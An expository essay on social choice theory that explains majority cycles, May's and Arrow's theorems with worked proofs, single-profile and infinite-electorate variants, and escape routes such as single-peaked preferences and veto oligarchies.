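# Can millions of conflicting preferences be combined into one coherent position? Arrow's theorem and the evidence around it

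## Majority cycles and what a collective position could be

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences, votes or judgements into one collective result. It began in the French Academy of Sciences, where Jean-Charles de Borda (in the Academy's volume for 1781) and the Marquis de Condorcet (in 1785) proposed rival ways of counting votes. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered much of the subject in pamphlets of 1873 to 1876, apparently without having read either man. *Voting* (Mclean, 2019) reports that the pages of Borda's paper in Dodgson's college library are still uncut. The economist Duncan Black revived the field in the 1940s, with a central result in 1948. Kenneth Arrow proved its best-known theorem in 1950 and 1951. It shows that no method of ranking three or more options from people's rankings alone can meet a short list of modest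 conditions for every set of preferences people might hold.

Condorcet had already found the difficulty behind Arrow's theorem, and three people are enough to show it. Person 1 ranks three options ABC (A best, then B, then C), person 2 ranks them BCA, and person 3 ranks them CAB. If they vote on two options at a time, A beats B 2–1 because persons 1 and 3 prefer it, and B beats C 2–1 because persons 1 and 2 prefer it. Yet C beats A 2–1, because persons 2 and 3 prefer it, even though A beats B and B beats C. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out, the group has no best option, although each of its members does. Whichever option the group adopts, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

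Majority cycles can persist in large populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the same paradox in a group of any size split into thirds. Suppose there are three million voters, with a million holding each of the three rankings. A beats B by two million votes to one million, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. A few changed votes would not break this cycle. Overturning A's win over B, for example, would take more than 500,000 people changing their minds about that pair, or more than a million new voters who all prefer B. A cycle depends on the proportion of people who hold each ranking, so adding people in the same proportions does not remove it. How likely those proportions are in a real electorate is a separate question.

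An alternative is an option that people rank or choose among, such as a candidate, a policy or a position. A profile is the list of everyone's rankings, so ABC, BCA, CAB is a profile for three people. An aggregation rule turns every profile it accepts into a collective result. Majority voting on each pair is one such rule. A preference is transitive if it ranks A above C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C. In the example, each voter's preference is transitive but the majority's is not. The majority margin of A over B is the number of people who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. It is one in the small example and a million in the large one. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative in a head-to-head majority vote.

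Condorcet's own examples had 60 voters and are less tidy than the textbook version, but in some ways more useful. Barnett translates two of them in *The French Connection*. In both, 23 voters put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. The two electorates differ only in how they rank their second and third choices.

| | Electorate 1 | Electorate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 23 |
| ACB | 23 | 0 |
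| BAC | 0 | 2 |
| BCA | 19 | 17 |
| CAB | 2 | 10 |
| CBA | 16 | 8 |
| A against B | B wins 35–25 | A wins 33–27 |
| B against C | C wins 41–19 | B wins 42–18 |
| C against A | C wins 37–23 | C wins 35–25 |

In electorate 1, C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 14 and B by 22, although C has the fewest first places. A would win an ordinary election, in which people name only their favourite, despite losing to both B and C head-to-head. Electorate 2 has a cycle and no Condorcet winner. The count of favourites is the same in both electorates, so asking people only for their first choice cannot show whether a population has a majority position.

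Condorcet was not much troubled by the cycle. He proposed accepting the majority verdicts in order of size and ignoring the weakest when they contradict those already accepted. In electorate 2 that means accepting B over C (42 votes) and C over A (35 votes) and discarding A over B (33 votes), which leaves the ranking BCA. This is a sensible answer for those numbers, but the method does not work for the three equal blocs, where every majority is the same size and so none is weakest. Barnett notes that scholars have found Condorcet's instructions too vague to follow with confidence when there are more than three alternatives.

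### Why the trouble starts at three

With only two alternatives no cycle can arise, and there is a strong argument that majority voting is the right rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered rules for choosing between two alternatives, x and y, where each person may prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent. May set four conditions:

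- the rule gives exactly one result (x, y or a tie) for every possible profile;
- it treats people alike, so that exchanging ballots between them changes nothing (anonymity);
- it treats the alternatives alike, so that if everyone's vote is reversed the result is reversed too (neutrality);
- if the result is a tie or a win for x, and one person then moves towards x while nobody else moves, x wins (positive responsiveness).

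Simple majority voting meets all four, and May proved that no other rule does. The proof below follows the version in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen 2009). Anonymity means that only the totals matter. Suppose the totals for x and y are equal and the rule picks x. If every vote is reversed, neutrality requires the rule to pick y. But the totals haven't changed, so the rule must still pick x, which is a contradiction. Equal totals therefore give a tie. If one person then moves towards x, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in favour of x, and x keeps winning as more people move the same way. So x wins whenever it has more votes, and by neutrality the same is true of y.

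All four conditions are necessary. For each one, Hansen lists a rule that violates it but satisfies the other three. Counting one person's vote twice, for example, violates anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for x violates neutrality. Three voters who may not abstain can produce eight profiles, and a rule can assign any of three results to each, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules, of which exactly one satisfies all four conditions.

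May thought the result would extend to more than two alternatives. He argued that the group's preferences on every pair determine the whole pattern of group choice, so the problem "reduces to the case of two alternatives". Arrow objected, in a passage Hansen reproduces, that this holds only if the pairwise results are transitive. If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, majority voting does not settle what the group should choose from all three. Arrow added that with more than two alternatives, several methods satisfy May's conditions, including electing the option with the most first choices and adding up points for rank, so the conditions no longer single out majority voting.

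The number of ways majority verdicts can contradict each other grows quickly as more alternatives are added. With n alternatives there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ignoring ties, each pair can go either way, so there are 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 possible patterns of majority verdicts. Only n! of these patterns (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) are transitive rankings. That is 6 patterns out of 8 for three alternatives, 24 out of 64 for four, and 120 out of 1,024 for five. Condorcet made this count in 1785. These fractions are not probabilities, since real voters do not produce every pattern equally often, but they show how restrictive transitivity is when there are many separate votes.

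### What "the collective position" might mean

The coherent average position of a large population could mean a collective ranking, a single winner, or a point between people's positions. A population can have one of these and lack another.

Arrow was looking for a collective ranking, which is a transitive ordering of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 paper that first set out the theorem, describes a community that must choose repeatedly among disarmament, cold war and hot war, sometimes with one of the three unavailable. With a ranking, the community can settle its order of preference once and then take the highest option available each time, which it cannot do if its preferences form a cycle. Arrow thought that Congress had recently provided a pure case of such a cycle in its handling of three proposals on education: no federal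 aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

A group can have a clear winner without having a majority ranking of all the alternatives. If the three-person example gains a fourth alternative, D, that everybody puts first, D beats each of the others 3–0, but A, B and C still form a cycle below it. The group can ignore that cycle if it has only one post to fill. A cycle matters for choosing a winner only when it is at the top.

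Dodgson gave an example of that kind, with eleven electors and four candidates. In head-to-head votes, a defeats d, d defeats c, and c defeats b, each by 6–5, but b defeats a by 7–4, completing the cycle. Dodgson's 1876 pamphlet, *A Method of Taking Votes*, calls such majorities "cyclical" and distinguishes them from two easier cases, in which one option is the first choice of more than half the electors or beats every other option in pairs. For a cycle, McLean explains, Dodgson wanted the chairman to tell the meeting how many votes would have to change for each option to beat all the others, and then to let people vote again. If the cycle persisted, there would be no election. In the example, b would beat every other option if just one elector moved it above c, so a second vote might well have settled the matter. In the population of three million, each option is more than half a million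 votes short of beating all the others.

The third possibility, a point between positions, comes closest to the everyday meaning of "average". It makes sense only where the alternatives lie along a scale or in some kind of space. Suppose three people setting a tax rate favour 20, 30 and 70 percent, and each likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite. The mean, 40 percent, is nobody's favourite and would lose a majority vote to the median, 30 percent, because the people who favour 20 and 30 both prefer 30 to 40.

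Black proved in 1948 why the median does better. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along one line that everyone shares, and each voter's support falls away on both sides of a favourite point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority cycles cannot occur and the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner. The middle point, the winner and the top of the collective ranking are then the same option, which may be why people assume that every population has a centre. The three blocs of a million have no such line, because whichever of A, B and C is placed in the middle, a million people rank it last.

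### What "impossible" might mean

The claim that millions of preferences cannot be combined is also ambiguous. It may mean that no rule can exist, that a rule exists but fails on certain profiles, or that a rule works but takes too many resources to use.

Under Arrow's theorem, no rule that takes rankings as input can meet all of Arrow's conditions, and this includes rules nobody has thought of yet. Faster computers or more voters would not change the result. The only ways to avoid it are to give up one of the conditions or to use something other than rankings as input.

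That is compatible with a rule working well most of the time. Majority voting on pairs gives a ranking for Condorcet's electorate 1 and a cycle for electorate 2. With three voters, three alternatives and no ties, 12 of the 216 possible profiles produce a cycle. Arrow was explicit that "the paradox need not occur", and his theorem establishes only that, for any rule that meets the other conditions, some profile exists on which the collective result is not an ordering. The proof does not show that any actual population has that profile, or one like it. Arrow nevertheless judged majority voting unsatisfactory unless the troublesome profiles could be ruled out in advance. This standard is reasonable for someone who must fix the rule before knowing what people will want, as when drafting a constitution. It is much less obviously right for someone who already holds three million completed rankings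 and can check whether they contain a cycle.

The amount of work involved was a worry from the beginning. Borda considered head-to-head comparisons but, Barnett reports, rejected them as an avoidable inconvenience because the number of pairs grows so fast. Twenty alternatives make 190 pairs. Thirty-two make 496, which Mclean gives as the number of matches that would have been needed for every player to meet every other at a lawn tennis championship of the 1880s. A computer can easily count 190 pairs, even with three million ballots. Searching every possible ranking of twenty alternatives for the best one is much harder, since there are about 2.4 billion billion of them. Both methods also require getting three million people to rank twenty alternatives first.

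## Arrow's theorem: the conditions, the proof and its reach

Condorcet's cycle shows that majority voting on pairs can fail to produce a consistent ranking, but it doesn't show whether a better rule exists. Borda, Condorcet and Dodgson each studied how particular methods behaved. Arrow instead listed properties that any acceptable method should have and looked for methods that have them all. No method does if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people.

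The conditions concern a fixed set of people and a fixed set of alternatives. In their now standard form, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every logically possible profile, including profiles in which some people are indifferent between alternatives.
- Social ordering: for every profile it accepts, the rule gives a transitive ranking of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties.
- The Pareto condition: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
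- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose every strict preference is also the collective preference, whatever the profile.
- The independence condition (in full, independence of irrelevant alternatives): if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of x against y is the same in both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arrow's description of these conditions as "value judgments" that express citizens' sovereignty and rationality in a very general form. He did not think they were self-evident, so we can ask what he offered in support of each, and what a rule that breaks it looks like.

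Arrow wanted an unrestricted domain because people may have to choose the rule before anyone knows their preferences. With three alternatives, a person can hold 13 different rankings (six without ties, six with one tie, and one that ties everything), so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. A committee that adopts majority voting only for single-peaked preferences violates the condition, because its rule gives no answer when the members' preferences aren't single-peaked along the same line. Arrow accepted that some problems need less than the full domain. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, the rule need not handle someone who wants less. A small restriction doesn't help much, because a typical proof of the theorem only requires that people can rank three of the alternatives in every possible way.

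Majority voting on pairs, applied to every profile, violates the social ordering condition. Arrow first defended this condition by saying that collective choice should "reflect rational choice-making", and the economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was transferring a property of individuals to groups. Arrow later gave a better reason, which was that a group's choice should not depend on the path it takes to get there. In the three-person example from the previous section, a meeting that votes on A against B first, and then puts the winner against C, ends with C. If it starts with B against C it ends with A, and if it starts with C against A it ends with B, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

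Arrow considered the Pareto condition "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". A ranking fixed by custom or scripture, regardless of what anyone prefers, violates it but meets the other four conditions. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even this condition conflicts, on an unrestricted domain, with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preferences prevail.

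Non-dictatorship is the clearest expression of citizens' sovereignty, and a monarchy in which the king's ranking becomes the country's ranking violates it. The requirement is weak, since a rule that counted one person's ballot a thousand times would satisfy it as long as enough other people could sometimes outvote that person.

The independence condition is the hardest to defend, and the Borda rule violates it. The rule gives an alternative one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. Suppose three people rank ABC and two rank BAC. A gets 8 points and B gets 7, so A comes first. If the two BAC voters switch to BCA, A drops to 6 points and B stays at 7, so B comes first. The collective ranking of A and B has reversed because two voters moved C above A, even though every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

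Arrow first argued for independence with the example of a candidate who dies after the poll. The choice among the survivors, he said, should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this example does not seem to illustrate the condition, because a death changes which alternatives are available, whereas independence compares two profiles in which people's preferences differ. In 1963 Arrow added that a society cannot observe preferences about alternatives that it cannot have. That may be right, but the condition also excludes preferences that a society can observe. Gerry Mackie gives the example of the American presidential election of 2000, in which the collective ranking of Bush and Gore would have to ignore how voters ranked Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot.

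Iain McLean gives a third argument, which Arrow did not make, that rules without independence reward dishonesty. In the Borda example, if the two voters sincerely rank BAC, they can make B win by pretending to prefer C to A. This seems to be the strongest reason for the condition, but it is a practical one and does not show that the other preferences are irrelevant.

### The proof

The proof uses the idea of a decisive group. A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group does, whatever anybody else prefers. It is simply called decisive if this holds for every pair of alternatives. A decisive group with one member is a dictator. The usual approach, set out in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), is to show first that a group decisive on one pair is decisive on all pairs, and then that some decisive group has only one member. Suppose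 that a rule meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship.

We start with a group G that wins a single contest against everyone else: everyone in G prefers x to y, everyone outside G prefers y to x, and the collective ranking puts x above y. We then add a third alternative, z, and consider a profile in which everyone in G ranks x above y and y above z, while everyone else puts y above both x and z and ranks those two however they like.

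1. People's preferences between x and y are the same as before, so independence puts x above y.
2. Everyone prefers y to z, so the Pareto condition puts y above z.
3. Social ordering requires transitivity, so x is above z.
4. Everyone in G prefers x to z, and the others may have any preference between them. By independence nothing else matters to the ranking of x against z, so G is decisive for x over z.

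A similar profile changes the other member of the pair. If everyone in G ranks zxy and everyone else puts both z and y above x, the Pareto condition puts z above x and G's earlier victory puts x above y. So z is above y, and G is decisive for z over y. Repeating these two moves reaches every pair. For example, x over z leads to y over z, which leads to y over x. Noguchi (2010) gives a version of this result in *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, using Sen's name for it, the field expansion lemma.

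This is the most surprising step in the proof. A country might reasonably want to let one region overrule everybody else about that region's schools and nothing else. Arrow's conditions don't allow this, because if the region's residents win one contest between two alternatives against the opposition of all other citizens, they win every contest on which they agree.

The next step makes a decisive group smaller. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive, so there is at least one such group to begin with. Take any decisive group G with two or more members, split it into two parts, G1 and G2, and suppose that people have these rankings:

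| Who | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | xyz |
| G2 | yzx |
| Everyone else | zxy |

Everyone in G prefers y to z, so the collective ranking puts y above z. It also has to put x somewhere. If x is above z, then G1 has won a contest against everyone else, because only G1 prefers x to z, and the field expansion lemma makes G1 decisive for every pair. If x is level with z or below it, then x is below y. Only G2 prefers y to x, so G2 has won a contest against everyone else and is decisive for every pair. One of the two parts must therefore be decisive. (When G is the whole population, there is nobody in the bottom row and the argument still works.)

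These are Condorcet's three rankings, but the argument does not depend on how many people hold each one. Majority voting avoids the conclusion only by failing to give a ranking. If the three groups are equally large, it produces a cycle, in which x has no rank. The Borda rule avoids the conclusion at an earlier step of the argument, because its result for x and z in one profile need not carry over to another.

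Suppose a million people are involved. If we split them into two groups of 500,000, at least one group is decisive, and we can split that group again. After ten splits a decisive group has at most 977 members, and after twenty it has one, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, which is more than a million. That person is a dictator, so the rule cannot also satisfy non-dictatorship. For a population of eight billion, 33 splits are enough, so adding people makes the proof slightly longer but does not weaken it.

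Each split in the proof is a deduction about a rule that is already fixed, so the person left at the end was a dictator under that rule from the start. There are other ways to identify the same person. According to Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Arrow first proved that a decisive voter exists and then that this voter is a dictator, and Salvador Barberà shortened the argument by looking for a voter whose change of mind changes the result.

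### A cycle for every rule

Proofs of this kind conclude that there is a dictator, which makes their connection to Condorcet's paradox hard to see. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2025) shows the connection directly. For any non-dictatorial rule that satisfies independence and the Pareto condition, its proof constructs a profile on which the collective preference is a cycle.

Three people and three alternatives, with no ties allowed, are few enough to check completely. There are 216 profiles and six possible collective rankings for each, so there are 6²¹⁶ rules that always give a ranking, a number with 169 digits. D'Antoni shows that a rule meeting the independence and Pareto conditions must treat every pair of alternatives the same way if it is to avoid contradiction. That leaves only eight candidates, all of which follow any unanimous preference:

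| Candidates | How they settle a pair when people disagree | Do they always give a ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Follow one particular person | Yes |
| 1 | Follow the majority | No |
| 1 | Follow the minority | No |
| 3 | Do the opposite of what one particular person wants | No |

Condorcet's profile rules out both majority and minority rule. A rule that contradicts person 1 also fails. Suppose person 1 ranks zyx, person 2 yzx and person 3 zxy. The rule puts x above y and y above z, because person 1 ranks both pairs the other way. But all three people prefer z to x, so the rule must also put z above x, which completes a cycle. The same argument excludes rules that contradict person 2 or person 3, so only the three dictatorships are left.

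Checking cases soon becomes impractical, since there are 128 candidates for four people, 32,768 for five and more than two billion for six. The general proof instead uses a group that can win against everyone else, though no smaller part of it can. Under majority voting with seven people, any four people form such a group. Suppose one of the four ranks xyz, the other three rank zxy, and the three people outside the group rank yzx. The four all prefer x to y, so x beats y 4–3. Only the three who rank zxy prefer z to y, and only the one who ranks xyz prefers x to z. No smaller part of the group can win, so y beats z 4–3 and z beats x 6–1.

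The same construction works for any rule in which such a group has at least two members. If one person can win alone but is not a dictator, some opposing group must be able to beat that person on another occasion. A profile that combines these two victories with unanimous agreement on the third pair then produces a cycle.

D'Antoni's cycles involve only three alternatives, so a fourth may still beat all three. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends D'Antoni's method to preferences with ties and proves that, for any rule meeting the other four conditions, some profile produces a cycle through all the alternatives. On that profile no alternative beats all the others, so the group has no collective favourite.

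### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no reason to expect a troublesome profile in practice. D'Antoni's procedure would find one for majority voting even in a country where everyone had always agreed about everything. Working out how often such profiles should arise, including in versions of the theorem for random preferences, requires different methods, based on probability.

Arrow's theorem guarantees a dictator only if a rule satisfies the other four conditions. The voting systems that countries use do not, so the theorem does not imply that somebody secretly rules every democracy. Plurality voting and the Borda rule violate independence, and pairwise majority voting violates social ordering. William Riker and others have taken the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. That follows only if all five conditions are part of what "the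 will of the people" means, and the arguments for independence are too weak to establish this.

A dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, has no opinions of his own and always adopts those of whoever is sitting closest. Whenever Zelig strictly prefers x to y, so does a neighbour, and together they are a majority. Zelig therefore fits the definition of a dictator on the profiles that can occur, although he never influences anything. The example depends on a restricted domain. If every profile is possible, there are some in which the dictator prevails against everyone else, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

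Arrow limited the theorem to rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. The proof does not apply to ballots that record grades or comparable utilities.

### Whether one profile is enough

Arrow's proof compares what a rule does on many profiles, nearly all of them imaginary, and several economists thought this made the proof irrelevant to their work. Ian Little argued in 1952 that if people's tastes changed, we should expect a new collective ordering but had no reason to demand that it resemble the old one in any particular way. Abram Bergson had introduced the "social welfare function" in 1938 as a way to write down ethical judgements about a whole society, and Paul Samuelson had developed it. In 1967 Samuelson insisted that such a function needs only one of the 2,197 possible profiles, the one people actually have. Anyone who already holds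 a million completed rankings can make the same objection.

In 1976 Parks and, independently, Kemp and Ng replied with impossibility theorems for a single profile. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, restate the result and reassess the dispute. The independence condition restricts nothing when there is only one profile, so the new theorems replace it with neutrality. Neutrality requires that if everyone ranks x against y as they rank z against w, the collective ranking must treat the two pairs alike. The theorems also require the profile to be varied enough that every logically possible pattern of preferences over three alternatives occurs somewhere among the actual alternatives. Given that variety, neutrality and the Pareto condition imply that one person's strict preferences all appear in the collective ranking.

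Samuelson complained that the impossibility followed transparently from a "gratuitous" axiom, and a society of two illustrates his point. Suppose person 1 prefers x to y, person 2 prefers y to x, and the collective ranking puts x above y. Neutrality then requires the collective ranking to side with person 1 in every other disagreement between them. If the collective ranking instead tied x and y, neutrality would require a tie in every disagreement. Now suppose both people prefer c to d but disagree about x against c and about x against d. Then x would tie with both c and d, so c and d would tie as well, which violates the Pareto condition.

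Neutrality also has ugly consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peter is rich and Paul is poor. Paul favours moving some of Peter's money to him, and Peter is against it. Both would hold the same views if Paul were rich and Peter were poor. Neutrality therefore permits taking from the rich to give to the poor only if it also permits taking from the poor to give to the rich. Samuelson wrote of a similar case that "one need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

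There is another reason to doubt that the 1976 theorems apply to a large electorate. A list of m alternatives contains m(m − 1)(m − 2) ordered triples, each of which can display one pattern. For three people, the theorems require 2,197 patterns, and therefore at least 15 alternatives. For a million people, they require 13 to the power of a million patterns, and the number of alternatives would have more than 371,000 digits. Economic theory can meet this requirement because its alternatives may be all the possible ways of distributing goods. A ballot with twenty alternatives has only 6,840 ordered triples. The proofs do not use every pattern, so less variety might be enough, but an ordinary ballot falls far short of the stated condition. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds because, as Aanund Hylland observed, a "dictator" in a single profile may just be a person who happened to be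 on the winning side of every issue.

Samuelson's own position had a weakness, however, because he rejected neutrality while praising independence, and the two are closely related. Independence, the Pareto condition and an unrestricted domain together imply something very like neutrality, as the field expansion lemma shows. Sen concluded that anyone who objects to neutrality, and to the axioms that lead to it, must also question Arrow's original theorem.

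Sen and Arrow both thought that the number of profiles was a distraction. Samuelson had said of the single profile that "it could be any one", which amounts to wanting a collective ranking for every profile without requiring any connection between the rankings. In Sen and Arrow's view, the disagreement was about whether to require such connections. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree, and conclude that the impossibility theorems did not undermine Bergson's and Samuelson's functions.

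That seems right, but it settles little. Fleurbaey and Mongin also call those functions useless for making policy, because their inventors never specified what form they should take beyond respecting unanimous preferences. The same problem arises with the million rankings. If nothing connects the result for this profile with the result for any other, any collective ranking that respects unanimity is allowed, and the million rankings give little basis for choosing one. People whose favourite has lost will also want to know whether the same method would have been applied if the ballots had been different. Independence is one way to guarantee an answer, though it may well demand too much. But a method with no such guarantee is hard to distinguish from the preference of whoever is combining the rankings.

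### Infinite electorates

The halving argument reaches a single person because a finite group can be halved only so many times. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that some rule meets all of Arrow's conditions when there are infinitely many voters and a finite number of alternatives, with at least three. Eastaugh (2023), in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, notes that Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published a proof.

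Kirman and Sondermann explained the difference two years after Fishburn. Under any rule that meets the other conditions, the decisive groups form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter, which has four properties:

- the whole population is decisive and the empty group is not;
- any group that contains a decisive group is decisive;
- the people whom two decisive groups have in common are themselves a decisive group;
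- if we divide the population in two, exactly one of the parts is decisive.

In a finite population, the decisive groups all have one member in common, and that person is the dictator. In an infinite population, they may have no common member. If they have none, every group that leaves out only finitely many people is decisive, and no finite group is.

This is less democratic than it sounds, because some of the decisive groups are tiny. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, considered a population like the points on a line, in which each person is a negligible share of the whole. They proved that every rule satisfying the Pareto and independence conditions then has arbitrarily small decisive groups. Any decisive group can be split in half, and one of the halves is decisive. After 20 splits the decisive group contains less than a millionth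 of the population, and after 30 less than a billionth. The paper's "invisible dictators" are the idealised limits of this shrinking. Noguchi describes them as dictators that actual individuals can approximate.

*Social Choice with Infinite Populations* (1997) has a similar result for alternatives that form a continuous space. The rule it constructs arranges people in an infinite sequence and adopts the limit of their preferences. With a finite number of people, the same rule adopts the preference of the last person on the list. An infinite list has no last person and so no dictator, but here too an arbitrarily small share of the population imposes its wishes on everyone else.

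Fishburn's rules are also impossible to use in practice. Eastaugh explains that, in standard set theory, proving they exist requires some form of the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without describing how to construct them. For a countable electorate (one whose members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), weaker assumptions are enough, but computation remains an obstacle. Eastaugh constructs a countable society, describable by a computer program, in which any non-dictatorial rule meeting Arrow's conditions would make it possible to solve the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no program can do. Mihara, in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, gives a concrete rule of this type, but applying it requires an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions no computer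 can.

An infinite electorate can consist of finitely many people if there are infinitely many possible states of the world and each person in each state counts as a separate voter. *The non-democratic side of regular sets* (2020) discusses this as another reading, also due to Mihara. It makes the mathematics less fanciful, but it doesn't help with a million completed ballots, because they form a finite profile and the halving argument still applies.

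## Collective rankings that exist when one condition is relaxed

Starr and Kravitz (2009), in *Salvaging Majority Rule*, point out that dropping one of Arrow's conditions makes it possible to satisfy all the others. Letting a king decide or imposing a fixed ranking would do this, but neither helps a population that wants to find its own position. The Borda rule and majority voting on single-peaked preferences are serious proposals, and theorists have also tried weakening the requirement for a complete ranking. All of these approaches use only rankings, and each has a drawback.

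### Preferences along one line

Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged along one shared line and each person likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from a favourite point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa ranks hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks cold, warm, hot; Baby ranks warm, hot, cold. Each has a different favourite, but majority voting ranks warm first, hot second and cold third, with every pairwise vote decided 2–1.

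Black (1948) pictured the motions before a committee as points on a horizontal axis and assumed an odd number of members. If the members are lined up in the order of their favourites, the middle member's favourite, m, beats every alternative in a majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner. For any alternative x to the left of m, everyone whose favourite is m or lies to its right prefers m to x, because m is either their favourite or closer to it on the same side. This group includes the middle member, so it is more than half of the committee and m beats x. The same argument works for alternatives to the right of m.

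If nobody is indifferent between alternatives, we also get a complete ranking. People's preferences among any three alternatives are still single-peaked, so by the argument above one of the three beats the other two, and they cannot form a cycle. An odd number of voters rules out ties, and majority verdicts without ties or three-way cycles are always transitive.

With an even number of voters, the result can fail, but only because of ties. Suppose two voters have the rankings CAB and BCA, which are single-peaked along the line B–C–A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Hervé Moulin's 1980 remedy is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking that is single-peaked along the same line. In a population of millions, this extra ballot changes only exact ties.

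Getting millions of people to fit one line exactly is much harder. Walsh (2015), in *Generating Single Peaked Votes*, explains how to construct the rankings that fit a given line. One of the line's two ends must be ranked last, and the remaining alternatives form a single-peaked ranking on a shorter line. Each new alternative therefore doubles the number of single-peaked rankings, while the number of all rankings grows much faster. With three alternatives, four of the six possible rankings fit a given line, but with ten, only 512 of 3,628,800 do.

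With three alternatives, a profile is single-peaked only if there is some alternative that nobody ranks last. If 100 people chose their rankings at random, the chance of this would be less than one in a hundred million billion. Real people do not choose at random, and *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) concludes from such figures that if even a small set of real ballots is single-peaked, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A better reason to doubt that a large population's preferences are single-peaked is that the definition allows no exceptions. In a population of three million, three people who each rank a different alternative last are enough to violate it, even if one of them misread the ballot.

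Black's conclusion can survive many exceptions, however. If m beats every rival by at least 100,000 votes among the people who fit the line, fewer than 100,000 others cannot overturn its victory, whatever their preferences. In 1969, Richard Niemi studied groups in which only some people fit the line by simulating votes on three alternatives. *Partial Single-Peakedness* reports that a transitive majority ranking became more likely as the share of single-peaked ballots rose, and also as the group grew. For a large population, then, it matters how closely preferences fit a single line. Real ballots provide evidence of this, and discussion might bring people closer to one.

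### Ties, vetoes and personal liberty

Arrow's social ordering condition applies to ties as well as to preferences. If the group is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, it must also be indifferent between x and z. Individuals often do not meet this condition. For example, someone may be indifferent between two cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar, because they cannot taste the difference, but not between two cups that differ by a thousand grains.

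The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed dropping this requirement for groups. Arrow later defended the requirement by arguing that a choice should not depend on the path that leads to it, but Charles Plott showed in 1973 that transitive strict preferences are enough to ensure this. The group can divide the alternatives into batches, choose from each batch and then choose among the winners, and the division will not affect the outcome. One suitable rule puts x above y if everybody prefers x to y, and otherwise declares a tie.

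All such rules give power to one group, the oligarchs. If the oligarchs all prefer one alternative to another, the collective ranking does too. If they disagree about a pair, the result is a tie, so each of them has a veto. Allan Gibbard proved this in a paper for a Harvard seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Amartya Sen taught in 1968–69, according to Weymark (2014) in *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, Gibbard (2014) calls this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the right of a single deputy to block business in the old Polish parliament.

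The halving step in the proof of Arrow's theorem shows where the vetoes come from. The collective ranking puts y above z, so x must be above z or below y, and either result makes one half of the group decisive. If ties need not be transitive, x can tie with both y and z. Then neither half is decisive, and the halving can stop while the group still has many members.

If everyone in a population of a million were an oligarch, a single dissenter would turn any collective preference into a tie, so almost all options would be tied. With ten oligarchs, there would be fewer ties, but the system would ignore the other 999,990 people whenever the ten agreed. A single oligarch would be Arrow's dictator. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, calls the system "vastly unsatisfactory".

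An even weaker requirement is that collective preferences never form a cycle, which still guarantees that some alternative is unbeaten. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, discuss a 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb about rules that meet this requirement, satisfy independence, treat alternatives alike and never penalise an alternative for gaining support. Under any such rule, if the population is divided into at least as many groups as there are alternatives, at least one group has a veto.

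With five alternatives and a million people, for example, some group of 200,000 has a veto, and if the rule treats people alike, every group of that size does. A larger version of Condorcet's cycle shows why. Suppose five equal blocs rank the alternatives ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. Then 800,000 people prefer A to B, and just as many prefer B to C, C to D, D to E and E to A. If 800,000 votes were enough to settle a pair, the result would be a cycle, so a rule that avoids cycles must require more than 800,000.

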